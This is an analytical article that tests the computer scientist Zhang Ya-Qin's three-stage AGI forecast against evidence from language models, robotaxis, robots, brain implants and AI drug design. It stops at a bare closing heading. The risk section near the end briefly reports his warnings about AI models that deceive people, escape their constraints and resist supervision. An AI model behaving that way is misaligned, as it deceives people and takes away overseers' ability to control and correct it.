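# Zhang Ya-Qin's three stages of AI: information, physical and biological intelligence

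## What Zhang forecasts and where he has said it

Zhang Ya-Qin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the things people can do, to arrive in three stages over about 15 to 20 years. He expects AI to match people first at handling information, which includes language, images, sound and video. It will then match them at perceiving and acting in the physical world, as driverless cars and robots do, and last in biology, which for him includes brain–computer interfaces, drug making and the life sciences.

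At 31, Zhang became the youngest-ever fellow of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. He founded Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, with Kai-Fu Lee and others. He was later a senior vice-president at Microsoft and president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, according to *时报访谈丨张亚勤院士：任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险* (2026), a China Economic Times interview published on NetEase. He retired from Baidu in October 2019 and joined Tsinghua two months later. There he founded the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which opened on 1 December 2020 (Bo, 2021, *独家对话张亚勤*).

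AIR works on the technologies that Zhang puts in his later stages. It started with transport, the industrial internet and health care, including drug discovery, and set up a joint research centre with Apollo, Baidu's driverless-car programme. By mid-2026 about a third of the industrial results at its innovation centre in Wuxi were in embodied intelligence, the common Chinese term for AI that has a body, such as a robotic hand or a driverless vehicle. That figure comes from CNFOL's *探寻人工智能 2026上线｜杨澜对话张亚勤* (2026), a promotional article for a video series. Ten companies have come out of the institute, including Helixon, which uses AI to develop drugs. Together they have raised about 15 billion yuan and have a combined valuation of 150 billion, according to Hai's *对话张亚勤* (2026), an interview for the business outlet Waves.

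Zhang has a professional stake in the stages he names, since his institute benefits from good news about robots or drug design. It is not clear that this leads him to forecast earlier dates. He told Hai that a valuation like 150 billion yuan means little, and that perhaps 20 of the several hundred robot companies now in business will be left in three or four years, which someone promoting a portfolio would probably have put differently.

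### The text of June 2024

The fullest statement of the forecast is *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of artificial intelligence"), a short text of 6 June 2024 (Zhang, 2024). It begins with five directions in which he expects large models to develop. Large models are AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from very large bodies of data. The five directions are models that combine many kinds of data, agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, efficient models that run on phones and PCs, physical intelligence, and biological intelligence. The three stages come later, in the last of five "views", under a line that leads from large models to AGI.

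In this text, information intelligence covers understanding and generating language, images, sound and video, and Zhang gives it 0 to 5 years. He gives physical intelligence, in which large models can understand and operate in physical surroundings, 0 to 10 years. He gives biological intelligence 0 to 20 years and describes it most loosely, as large models that connect to living things. This category covers the human body, brain–computer interfaces, organisms, pharmaceuticals and the life sciences. He separately puts AGI 15 to 20 years away.

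Zhang expects AI to pass what he calls a "new Turing test" within each window. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a judge holds a typed conversation with a machine, which passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, credited ChatGPT in a spring 2024 text with being the first system to pass that test. The new test applies the human standard to other domains, but it has no procedure, no judges and, for the most part, no pass mark. Zhang comes closest to setting one for driving, where the car must be at least ten times as safe as a human driver and also handle like an experienced one. He offers no comparable figure for images or the life sciences. According to Tsinghua PBCSF's *Min Zhu and Zhang Ya-Qin Discuss the “AI+” Era* (2025), students and alumni questioned him at Tsinghua in September 2025 on topics including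 the limits of the Turing test in an age of multimodal models (models that take in more than text).

Counted from June 2024, the windows close in 2029, 2034 and 2044, and AGI falls between 2039 and 2044. The windows overlap because they all open in June 2024. In his forecast, work on language models, robotics and biology is under way from the start, and only the latest finishing dates come in order.

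Zhang's forecasts for the three kinds of intelligence set only a latest date, so only a missed deadline would contradict them. An AI-designed drug in 2026 does not, and neither would a robot that reached human level in 2028. His AGI forecast also rules out anything before 2039, which fits a little awkwardly with the others. If AI passed the test in all three domains by 2032, it would meet all three deadlines but arrive too early for his AGI forecast to be correct.

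### One technology for three domains

Zhang includes robots and protein chemistry in the same forecast as chatbots because he thinks the same methods can serve for all of them. In a dialogue with the economist Zhu Min at Tsinghua's PBC School of Finance on 30 September 2025, he named tokenization, the scaling law and emergence as three concepts behind the current advances (Tsinghua PBCSF, *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin*, 2025).

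A token is a small unit of data with a number attached. A language model splits a sentence into words or parts of words and replaces each with its number from a fixed list. It learns from a vast number of examples to predict which token comes next. Tokens can also represent data other than words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, so it resembles text in a twenty-letter alphabet. An image can go in as a grid of small patches, and the points from a driverless car's laser scanner can go in as small blocks of space. AIR's spring text mentions proteins, cells, genes and brain signals among the possible inputs. One kind of model can in principle learn from all of these data once they are turned into tokens.

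The scaling law is the observed regularity that models improve predictably as developers give them more data, more computing power and more parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Zhang states it in words. Researchers usually write it as a power law, for instance

L(N) = E + A / N^α

where L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters, E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Because α is well below 1, each further gain takes a multiplication of size and not just an addition. A similar formula holds for the quantity of data. The attraction for developers is that they can estimate how well a much larger model will predict before they pay for it.

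Emergence means that models above a certain size have abilities that smaller models lack. In the interview that CNFOL promoted, Zhang compares it to a person's sudden flash of insight. He also uses "industrial emergence" to mean the spread of AI through one sector after another. This second sense describes adoption and is not evidence about what a larger model will be able to do.

Together, these ideas give a reason to expect progress in robotics and biology from methods that worked on text, but they don't tell us when to expect it. The timing depends heavily on how much data each domain has, and Zhang's 2026 interviews include details on this that his 2024 text leaves out. He told Hai that digital intelligence, his newer name for information intelligence, moved fast because the internet had accumulated text, pictures and video for more than 20 years. The physical world has no such store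 of data, its settings are scattered, and its machines are made of matter, which does not follow Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. In NetEase's *新质策源导刊丨AI的起点和终点是帮助更多人* (2026), an interview of 29 October, he added that results in the digital domain are easy to check. A program can try, fail and correct itself inside a computer, while a robot has to wait for things to happen.

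A shortage of data is a good explanation of why robots should lag behind language models, but it only partly explains why biology comes last. Biology is not always short of data, since public databases hold enormous numbers of protein sequences. But experiments on living things, especially patients, take a very long time to produce results.

Zhang does not think scaling will be enough. In the 2024 text he called for new algorithms that are a hundred times more efficient, and thought they might displace the dominant model designs within five years. By September 2025 he held that the scaling law was slowing in pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from raw data, and that effort was moving to later training, cheaper operation and agents. His forecast of 15 to 20 years therefore allows time for inventions that nobody had made when he wrote, but he gives no calculation of how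 much time they need.

### What counts as AGI

Zhang defined AGI in March 2025 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. In Chen's *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, an interview for the Global Times, he says AGI means surpassing the great majority of people at the great majority of tasks, and that the great majority means more than 95%.

Read strictly, this requires a system to do better than more than 95% of people on more than 95% of all tasks. The range of tasks makes the condition severe, because it includes nursing, cooking and plumbing. A system that works only through a screen would fail, however good it is at mathematics, which is presumably why AGI has to come after robots.

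The difficulty of the other threshold, outperforming 95% of people, depends on which people Zhang means. If he means everyone, a system needs very little skill to meet it at translating Hungarian or reading an X-ray, because most people cannot do these tasks at all. If he means people who do the task for a living, the system must be close to the best in every trade. He does not specify, and the difference could easily change the forecast date by several years.

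Biological intelligence fits Zhang's definition of AGI badly, because there is no human performance to surpass at connecting a model to a nervous system. Yet in both the Boao interview and the 2024 text, he expects AGI to take as long as biological intelligence. From the definition alone, a reader might expect AGI at about the time physical intelligence arrives, in the mid-2030s, and would not see why brain–computer interfaces should delay it. Zhang said in September 2025 that there were no clear algorithms for intuition, emotion or consciousness, but his definition doesn't require AGI to have these if it performs well enough without them.

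### How the dates have moved

Zhang has repeated the forecast often. In 2026 he spoke more about physical AI than about AGI, for example in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (Ge, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He uses "ChatGPT moment" to mean the point at which a technology first visibly works at about human level.

| Date | Venue | Wording | Implied year |
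|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Text from AIR | AGI may take ten or even twenty years | AGI 2034–2044 |
| 6 June 2024 | Text by Zhang | Information 0–5 years, physical 0–10, biological 0–20; AGI 15–20 | By 2029, 2034 and 2044; AGI 2039–2044 |
| March 2025 | Boao Forum, interview with Chen | Information about 5 years, physical about 10, biological about 15–20; AGI 15–20 | 2030, 2035 and 2040–2045; AGI 2040–2045 |
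| 30 September 2025 | Dialogue with Zhu Min, report by Tsinghua PBCSF | Timeline for AGI: information about 4 years, physical 10, biological 15–20 | 2029, 2035 and 2040–2045 |
| 4 June 2026 | Yicai, interview with Ge | "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI in around five years; biological AI needs longer | About 2031 for physical AI; none for AGI |
| 29 October 2026 | China Economic Times, on NetEase | Four to five years until wide use of embodied AI in fairly specific industrial or social settings | 2030–2031 for that use |

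Between the spring of 2024 and June of that year, Zhang raised the lower end of his AGI forecast from ten years to 15. He gave "15 to 20 years" in June 2024 and again nearly 16 months later, which moved the implied range from 2039–2044 to 2040–2045. With numbers this round, a one-year shift is a small revision, and it may only mean that he has a favourite phrase. Still, he did not bring the date closer, even though AI improved a good deal in those months.

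Information intelligence is the only stage for which Zhang adjusted the number of years to account for the time that had passed. His estimate of "about 4 years" in September 2025 still leads to 2029, his original deadline. His forecast for biological intelligence changed less visibly, from 0 to 20 years in the original text to "about 15 to 20" at Boao. The new minimum removes the awkward possibility of an early finish but makes a stronger claim about biology.

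The figures from 2026 are for different milestones. A first convincing demonstration of physical AI in about 2031 is compatible with human-level performance in 2034 or 2035, and wide use in selected factories is a third milestone. Ge's article gives no year for AGI. Neither does the November interview on NetEase, which mentions physical and biological intelligence as areas into which the risks of AI could spread, nor Caixin's *张亚勤：AI智能分布将出现三类二八分化* (2026), a report on a speech Zhang gave at an Intel event on 22 September. He made other forecasts in that speech, including that 80% of large models will have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them. He may have been answering other questions, but he neither withdrew nor repeated the estimate of 15 to 20 years in these later appearances, so it is best read as an estimate from 2024 and 2025.

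### Where the threefold division comes from

Zhang told Hai in June 2026 that he had divided intelligence into digital, physical and biological ten years earlier, which would be 2016, when he was at Baidu. His 2021 interview with Bo does not support this. He already discussed much of the later content in that interview, including drug design, gene analysis and driverless cars, which he thought might become AI's largest application. But he sorted AIR's work by industry and did not use the three kinds of intelligence. The AIR text of spring 2024 names all three but does not give a separate date for each.

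His book *智能涌现* ("The emergence of intelligence") came out in March 2025 and gathers ten years of his thinking, according to the November interview. This is compatible with what he told Hai, but a 2025 book is weak evidence of what he thought in 2016, so for now the earlier date rests on his own recollection. In a passage Chen quotes from the book, Zhang argues that a fourth industrial revolution must grow out of earlier scientific and industrial progress, and that AI is the technology that fits.

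Another possible origin is the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase popularised in 2016 by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. Schwab described a fusion of technologies across the physical, digital and biological spheres. Those are Zhang's three domains, and Zhang traces his division to the same year. He also attended the Forum's 2019 meeting in Davos as president of Baidu. He could have taken the idea from Schwab, or both could have picked up a way of sorting technologies that was in general circulation. Zhang's 2024 text calls AI the engine of the fourth industrial revolution but mentions neither Schwab nor the Forum, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that he borrowed the idea. The two accounts also differ, since Schwab described spheres that blend into one another and Zhang added deadlines.

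## Language models, driverless cars and robots: the first two stages checked

### Conversation, mathematics and pictures

Zhang expects AI to match people at language, images, sound and video by 2029. His institute had credited ChatGPT with passing Turing's original test by spring 2024, which was probably premature. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, later ran a controlled version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then picked which was the person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed when told to play a shy young internet user, and judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions. GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, was given no role and failed with 21%, slightly less than ELIZA,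 a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Zhang's new Turing test still has no protocol, so checking the first stage requires other evidence. In mathematics, AI is already far beyond most people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. It also cites a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For video, there is at least evidence of demand. In the introduction to its October interview with Zhang, which NetEase republished, China Economic Times reported that 430,000 micro-dramas (very short serials) were released in the first eight months of 2026. AI made more than 90% of them. The number of serials is a poor guide to their quality, and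 the newspaper also complained that the plots are much alike.

AI is weaker at understanding pictures, which Zhang's 2024 text includes in the first stage. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. They built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated run and every close variant.

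Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The researchers also chose questions that a model had already got wrong, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on easy questions picked at random. But most of the errors, 73%, were in visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text.

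AI reached Zhang's first stage in conversation and text about four years early. It is close in pictures but unreliable. With three years left, 2029 looks like a safe prediction.

### Will something replace the Transformer?

Zhang made a riskier prediction about how the models work. In his 2024 text, he predicted that new technology would overturn Transformer, diffusion and autoregressive models within five years. He repeated the prediction in December 2025, which moves the deadline from 2029 to 2030.

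A Transformer is a neural network in which each token can draw directly on other tokens in the input, however far away they are. An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture or video is left. Only the Transformer is strictly an architecture. The other two are methods of generating output, and developers often build both with Transformers. A language model that wrote by diffusion would therefore replace autoregression but not the Transformer, and Zhang doesn't say whether that would count.

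Judging from published designs, nothing had displaced any of the three by the end of 2026, but this evidence is limited because the leading companies keep most details of their models secret. Zhang listed agents and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) among the things the new systems would need. Both have become central since 2024, but developers added them to Transformers. He also wanted a hundredfold gain in efficiency. In a 2025 editorial for the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*, he wrote that the cost of running a model falls by 90% every year. At that rate, models would become a hundred times cheaper to run in two years without any new architecture, although cheaper chips account for some of the saving. The prediction has three or four years left, and it would be easier to judge if he had specified what share of new models must use something else.

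### Why machines in the physical world learn slowly

In the October interview Zhang named three bottlenecks for physical AI: data, atoms (his shorthand for slow feedback) and scale. Robot data are scarce, scattered and in different formats, and companies don't share them. Scale is limited because there are few robots, so each new version has little experience to learn from. Engineers also haven't settled how a small model in the robot and a large one in the cloud should work together and keep improving.

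Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, told a forum in July that robots have perhaps 10,000 times less training data than the leading language models, according to *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青* (Dong, 2026). He thinks a robot will need around 100 million hours of data before it can follow open-ended instructions and do common chores straight out of the box. One robot recording 2,000 hours a year, a normal working year for a person, would take 50,000 years to collect that much. About 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold worldwide in 2025, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a reprinted industry release. If all of them only recorded data, at the same rate, they would need about seven years.

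Robots don't have to collect all of this data themselves. Zhang told Hai that it can also come from first-person recordings of people at work and from simulation. His institute works on a loop that it calls real-to-sim-to-real. Engineers first rebuild a real place inside a computer, including its shapes, its materials and the way things move. The robot's software then practises there, where a fall does no damage and many copies can train at once. The engineers then move the software to a real machine and, in Zhang's version, use what happens there to correct the simulation. This deals mainly with the slow feedback. Zhang admits that a skill that works in the simulator may not work outside it. For example, a small error in how the simulator treats friction could make a robot's hand drop things. He expects a breakthrough soon, but only in specific settings.

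Another response is to borrow from language models. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the red box on the shelf" and outputs movements for the arm and hand. Developers can start from a model that can already recognize boxes and shelves, so they need less robot data. Zhang objects that words describe movement badly. It is hard to say exactly how tightly to hold an egg. Some researchers therefore go straight from vision to action and use language only as an aid.

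World models instead predict what will happen next from the present scene and a possible action, so a robot can compare several actions before it moves. Zhang thinks the eventual method will probably combine world models with VLAs. In People's Daily's *Physical AI accelerates toward real-world applications* (2026), Ma Xiaojian, who heads a joint laboratory of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, also expects the main technical routes to converge. A Baidu executive claims in the same article that training cycles have shortened from weeks to hours. Faster training saves computing time but does little to relieve the shortage of data and robots.

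Both approaches depend on vision, which Zhang calls a robot's most important input. The weakness that Kelly and colleagues measured in the first stage could therefore also affect the second. But counting mugs in a photograph is a different task from picking one up, and robots have other sensors.

### Driverless cars

These problems are mildest for cars, which move on a flat surface and have already recorded a great deal of data, as Zhang pointed out in October. But Zhu Konglin, who studies autonomous driving at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, considers cars a demanding test. He told Mi (2026), in *Deploying AI in the physical world poses new challenges, expert says*, that large models still reason too slowly for decisions that a car must make almost instantly. Rare and extreme situations are also the hardest to collect data on. In 2024, Zhang proposed using generative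 models to produce extra examples of such situations, and having a fast model in the car work alongside a large one in the cloud.

Zhang predicted that 2025 would bring the "ChatGPT moment" of driverless cars, when they would drive like an experienced human in a large city with complicated traffic. This was roughly right. Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025 for its taxi service, Apollo Go. Waymo, the American company owned by Google's parent, now gives more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Zhang's 2025 editorial makes his prediction a little harder to judge, because it puts a "DeepSeek moment" for driverless cars in about 2030. He doesn't explain how the two moments differ, but DeepSeek is the Chinese company that startled the industry in early 2025 with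 a cheap and capable language model, so he may mean the point at which the technology becomes affordable.

The cars have not yet reached Zhang's bar of ten times human safety. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They therefore had 18% as many crashes, and

1 / (1 − 0.82) = 1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6

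so by this measure the cars are between five and six times as safe. To be ten times as safe they would need 90% fewer injury crashes, which means that the crashes that remain would have to fall by another 44%. Waymo made the comparison itself, and it covers the places where Waymo chooses to drive. Nor can it settle the matter for deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three in 270 million, and even a perfect record over that distance would be too short to prove a tenfold gain.

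In October Zhang said the leading companies' driverless cars were already safer than human drivers. Waymo's figures support that claim, but it sets a much lower standard than the one he set in 2024.

He also wanted the cars to handle like an experienced driver, and the news on that in November 2026 was worse. Several Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of them with no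 fix yet. Almost any licensed driver would understand that the parked patrol cars were blocking the road, so trying to pass them looks like the lack of common sense that Zhang names as a core weakness of robots. Injury counts barely reflect this kind of failure.

His forecast for 2030 is the least likely of the three to come true. He expects 10% of new cars to have Level 4 capability, meaning they can drive themselves within set areas or conditions without a human on standby. The 2025 editorial raises this to more than 10%. The world buys roughly 90 million new vehicles a year, so a tenth would be about nine million. If each Waymo car gives 20 rides a day, half a million rides a week requires about 3,600 cars. Taxi companies can't close that gap in four years. Carmakers would have to build the technology into millions of private cars, but most of the evidence that it works comes from fleets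 that a company maintains, monitors and keeps within areas it knows. If Zhang means China alone, the figure is smaller but still in the millions.

### Will robots outnumber people?

Zhang said in 2024 that robots would outnumber people in about ten years. Chen reported the same ten-year forecast in March 2025. A year later the Beijing-based World Internet Conference quoted a date of around 2035, and in October 2026 Zhang again said about ten years. The implied date has slipped from about 2034 to about 2036, roughly as much time as has passed since 2024.

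By robots he means intelligent machines for industry, public life and the home, including humanoids. He told Chen that within ten years they would cost about as much as phones, so that everyone would want one and could afford it. The current count is a long way off. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The United Nations expects about 8.9 billion people in 2035. To go from one number to the other in ten years, the stock would have to grow each year by

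(8,900 / 5)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 1.11

or 111%. It would have to more than double every year for a decade. At the present 9% it would reach about 12 million.

Factory robots are the wrong baseline if most of the new robots are to be in homes. But even if 100 million robots of all kinds already exist, a figure that leaves plenty of room for vacuum cleaners, the total would have to grow by 57% a year. The federation counted a 37% rise in consumer robot sales in 2025, so even the fastest-growing part of the market is growing too slowly.

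A more basic problem is that Zhang doesn't expect the household robots to be ready. He told Hai in June 2026 that general-purpose robots for the home might take more than ten years, because homes are unpredictable and some of the science is still missing. In October he added that humanoids cost more than ordinary families can afford. It's hard to see where several billion robots would go by 2036 if not into homes. That number might be reachable if it includes virtual robots, such as chat companions and secretaries, which Zhang also mentions when he imagines ten robots per person some decades from now. Such software could quickly outnumber people, but it would belong to the first stage.

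### Factories first, homes later

His estimates for particular uses are more careful. He expects robots to take four to five years to spread widely in fairly specific industrial or social settings. He recommends starting in factories, where the surroundings change little and robots can use wheels instead of legs, which cuts the cost by about a third.

AgiBot's results suggest that some of this is already possible. Dong reports that its robots succeed 99.99% of the time on an electronics production line. At that rate, a robot repeating a ten-second task around the clock would fail slightly less than once a day. The figure comes from the company and covers only one kind of work. Common tasks in unfamiliar places are much harder, and for those Yao would be content with a basic success rate of 70% to 80%.

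It is less clear whether factories need such robots. Ma says that conventional automation is still cheaper for work that follows a fixed routine, and that physical AI has the advantage where conditions change or the job is dangerous. People's Daily cites Tiangong, a humanoid that inspects power grids in remote mountains. The federation, in the release that LiveNews.co.nz reprinted, finds no strong business case yet for humanoids, particularly in industry, and notes that many of them still need a remote human operator. Older machines compete best in the same settings that Zhang considers easiest for the new robots.

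Several people in the industry are more optimistic than Zhang, who told Ge in June that the "ChatGPT moment" of physical AI was about five years away. Speakers at Yao's forum said two to five years. In August, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said two to three years at the earliest, according to NetEase Intelligence's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻* (2026). Unitree had gone public the day before and its shares had closed 460% above the issue price, so he had reasons to sound confident. The forecasts also differ in what would count as the moment. A robot that does three out of four chores without help might satisfy Yao, but it would be well short of human level.

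Zhang's deadline for human-level physical intelligence is 2034 or 2035. His 2025 editorial similarly predicts that robots will be near or at human dexterity in about 2035 and widely used in homes and factories. But his estimate of "more than ten years" for household robots, counted from June 2026, means after June 2036. The later estimate is more plausible, given how little robot data exists. If the physical stage includes ordinary housework, Zhang no longer expects AI to complete it by 2035.

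## Biological intelligence: brain implants, drugs and the risks of the later stages

### What the third stage contains

Zhang expects the biological stage to take until 2044, ten years longer than robots, and it combines two different projects. One joins AI to a living body. A brain–computer interface, for example, picks up signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine such as an artificial hand. The other uses AI in biological research, mainly to find drugs. This work relies partly on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Researchers are building them for proteins and cells, and Zhang told Ge that the ultimate goal was a universal one for the life sciences.

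It isn't clear which project defines the stage. Zhang told Chen in March 2025 that brain–computer interfaces typify it, but his 2025 editorial leaves them out and lists drug discovery and precision medicine among the most disruptive breakthroughs of the next ten years. A breakthrough doesn't require human-level performance, so the editorial doesn't contradict his later deadline, but it does suggest that the two projects could finish many years apart.

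Zhang's new Turing test has no procedure in any domain, and it is especially hard to define for biology. Even the original test is a doubtful way to judge whether a machine has become intelligent. Deng Ketao and Zhang Guihong argue in *The Possibility of Machine Intelligence* that Turing never claimed that a machine that passed would therefore be intelligent.

The original test at least compares a person and a machine at the same task. But if a listener had to decide whether a pianist or a brain-controlled machine was playing, the machine could pass by playing a recording, without using any signals from the brain. A useful test has to check that the machine does what the patient intends, for instance by telling the patient which movement to attempt and measuring how quickly and accurately the machine makes it. Zhang's institute came closest to setting a pass mark in its spring 2024 text,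 which predicts artificial hands that write, pour coffee and shake hands just like normal ones.

For drugs, one could ask whether candidates designed by AI succeed more often than those designed by chemists. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. To show that AI had doubled this to two in ten, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 20% risk of missing a real effect, researchers would need about

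n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

candidates of each kind. Many of them would spend most of a decade in trials. Even if AI were already twice as good as chemists in 2026, the approval figures might not prove it until well into the 2030s.

### Playing the piano by brain signals

The spring 2024 text predicts more concretely that in ten years, around 2034, people will be able to use their brain waves to make a machine play the piano, and that the research behind such devices will have turned into products. That is ten years before the deadline for the whole stage.

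The first products took only two years. In March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, for people aged 18 to 60 whose arms and legs are paralysed after a neck injury. The company's core team comes from a neuro-engineering laboratory at Tsinghua, Zhang's university, according to Yicai's *Chinese Startup Neuracle's BCI System Is First in World to Be Cleared*. Surgeons set a processor into the skull and lay electrodes on the brain's outer membrane, so nothing enters the brain tissue. Software detects when the patient intends to grasp something, and an air-powered glove closes the hand.

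In Neuracle's main trial, researchers scored how well 32 patients could grasp without the glove, before and after treatment. After six months, 22 patients (68.8%) had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, and after twelve months 26 had (81.3%), according to Yicai's *上海首例NEO脑机接口植入患者术后两周年，他的生活有了哪些变化？* (2026). One patient, who had the operation in November 2024, can now pick up a small steel ball with bare fingers. He also trains with the system for an hour and a half a day and practises further without it. Because the figures compare patients only with their own earlier scores, they can't separate the effect of the implant from the effect of a year's exercise.

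NEO is still far from letting a patient play the piano, because it detects only the intention to grasp. At one detection per second, the patient would send at most one bit of information per second. Choosing one of 88 piano keys takes log₂(88) ≈ 6.5 bits, so a slow tune with two notes a second needs about 13 bits per second. A model trained on music could reduce that number by predicting many of the notes, but the patient would then choose fewer of them.

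Other implants give their users finer control. A paralysed man in a Chinese Academy of Sciences trial steered a wheelchair through his neighbourhood by thought and sent a robotic dog to fetch a food delivery, according to Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2026). *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work* (Liu Yang and Zhang Weilan, 2026) describes three patients who move a computer cursor with a StairMed implant. StairMed says the delay between thought and command is under 50 milliseconds. Anyone who can steer a cursor that well could probably pick out a slow melody on an on-screen keyboard, so the easiest version of Zhang Ya-Qin's prediction will likely come true well before 2034. Playing with ten independent fingers is much harder, and he doesn't say which kind of playing he means.

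A patient in Wuhan who was partly paralysed after brain surgery can already play simple tunes after training with an interface that needs no implant, according to People's Daily Online's *BCI training could help restore fine motor skills* (2026). The device helped her recover the use of her own hand, and she now plays without it, which is surely better for a patient than having a machine play for her.

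Only about 120 patients in China have lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026). The trials aim to restore lost abilities, but Zhang hopes for more than that. His institute's text predicts artificial legs that run faster than natural ones and, in fifty or a hundred years, a form of life that merges silicon with carbon. He told Chen that a person's IQ might in future be 1,200 instead of 120. The trials of 2025 and 2026 don't show whether that is possible.

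### Drug trials and protein designs

AI has gone further in drug development. Insilico Medicine, which uses generative AI to find drugs, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI to identify the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. In an early trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The gain is modest, since healthy adults can breathe out three to five litres, but patients with this disease can normally breathe out less air over time.

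An early trial of this kind is too small and short to show that a drug works. In July 2026 Insilico Medicine therefore announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. AI can't shorten such a trial much, because the researchers have to wait to see whether the patients' lungs get worse.

Rentosertib came from software built for drug discovery. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models, which also write essays and code, can design proteins. The report describes laboratory tests on five target proteins. The task was to design a small protein that sticks to the target, as many drugs do. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that fit.

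The laboratory tested 322 designs and found that 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. ifeng's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out that RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, achieved 19% in its original 2023 paper. OpenAI replies that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen the designs before testing and what they count as binding. That is fair, but it also applies to OpenAI's result. GPT-6.2 supplied the shapes, while specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test.

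GPT-6.2 did better when it started from an existing binder. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. This task is easier because a protein that already binds shows roughly what shape is needed.

Zhang told Ge that the ultimate goal of biological AI was a universal model for the life sciences. OpenAI called its paper *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology*. The title is too grand, since the models are still worse than specialized ones at predicting complete protein structures, and proteins are only one part of biology. Still, a model from Zhang's information stage is doing work that he puts in the biological one, without needing advances in robotics first. His three stages therefore fit drug design poorly, though they fit drug testing quite well, because a protein that binds in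 a dish may still be toxic or never reach the right tissue, and only years of trials can rule that out. This makes his late date for biology more convincing than his account of what the stage contains.

### How the risks grow

Zhang's institute also sorted the dangers of AI roughly by stage in its spring 2024 text. Information intelligence brings deception, such as the fake recordings of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before that year's American election. Once AI extends to physical and biological systems, a model that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands can do far more damage. The institute compares the last danger, a threat to human survival, to nuclear weapons and pandemics, but doesn't tie it to any stage.

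His later statements are harder to reconcile. In March 2025 he told Chen that AI risk deserves as much attention as nuclear weapons, but also that the technical risks can be overcome. He said the biggest risk was "AI isolation", in which geopolitics splits the world's AI into separate systems and holds back everyone's development. It is odd to rank this above threats to human survival. By the time of his 2025 editorial he sounded more worried about the technology itself, and warned of models that deceive people, escape their constraints and resist supervision. In June 2026 he told Ge that the risks come from malfunction, misuse and social disruption. His example of malfunction was a failure of AI agents or robots with access to power grids, nuclear plants or financial networks.

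### Red lines and responsible owners

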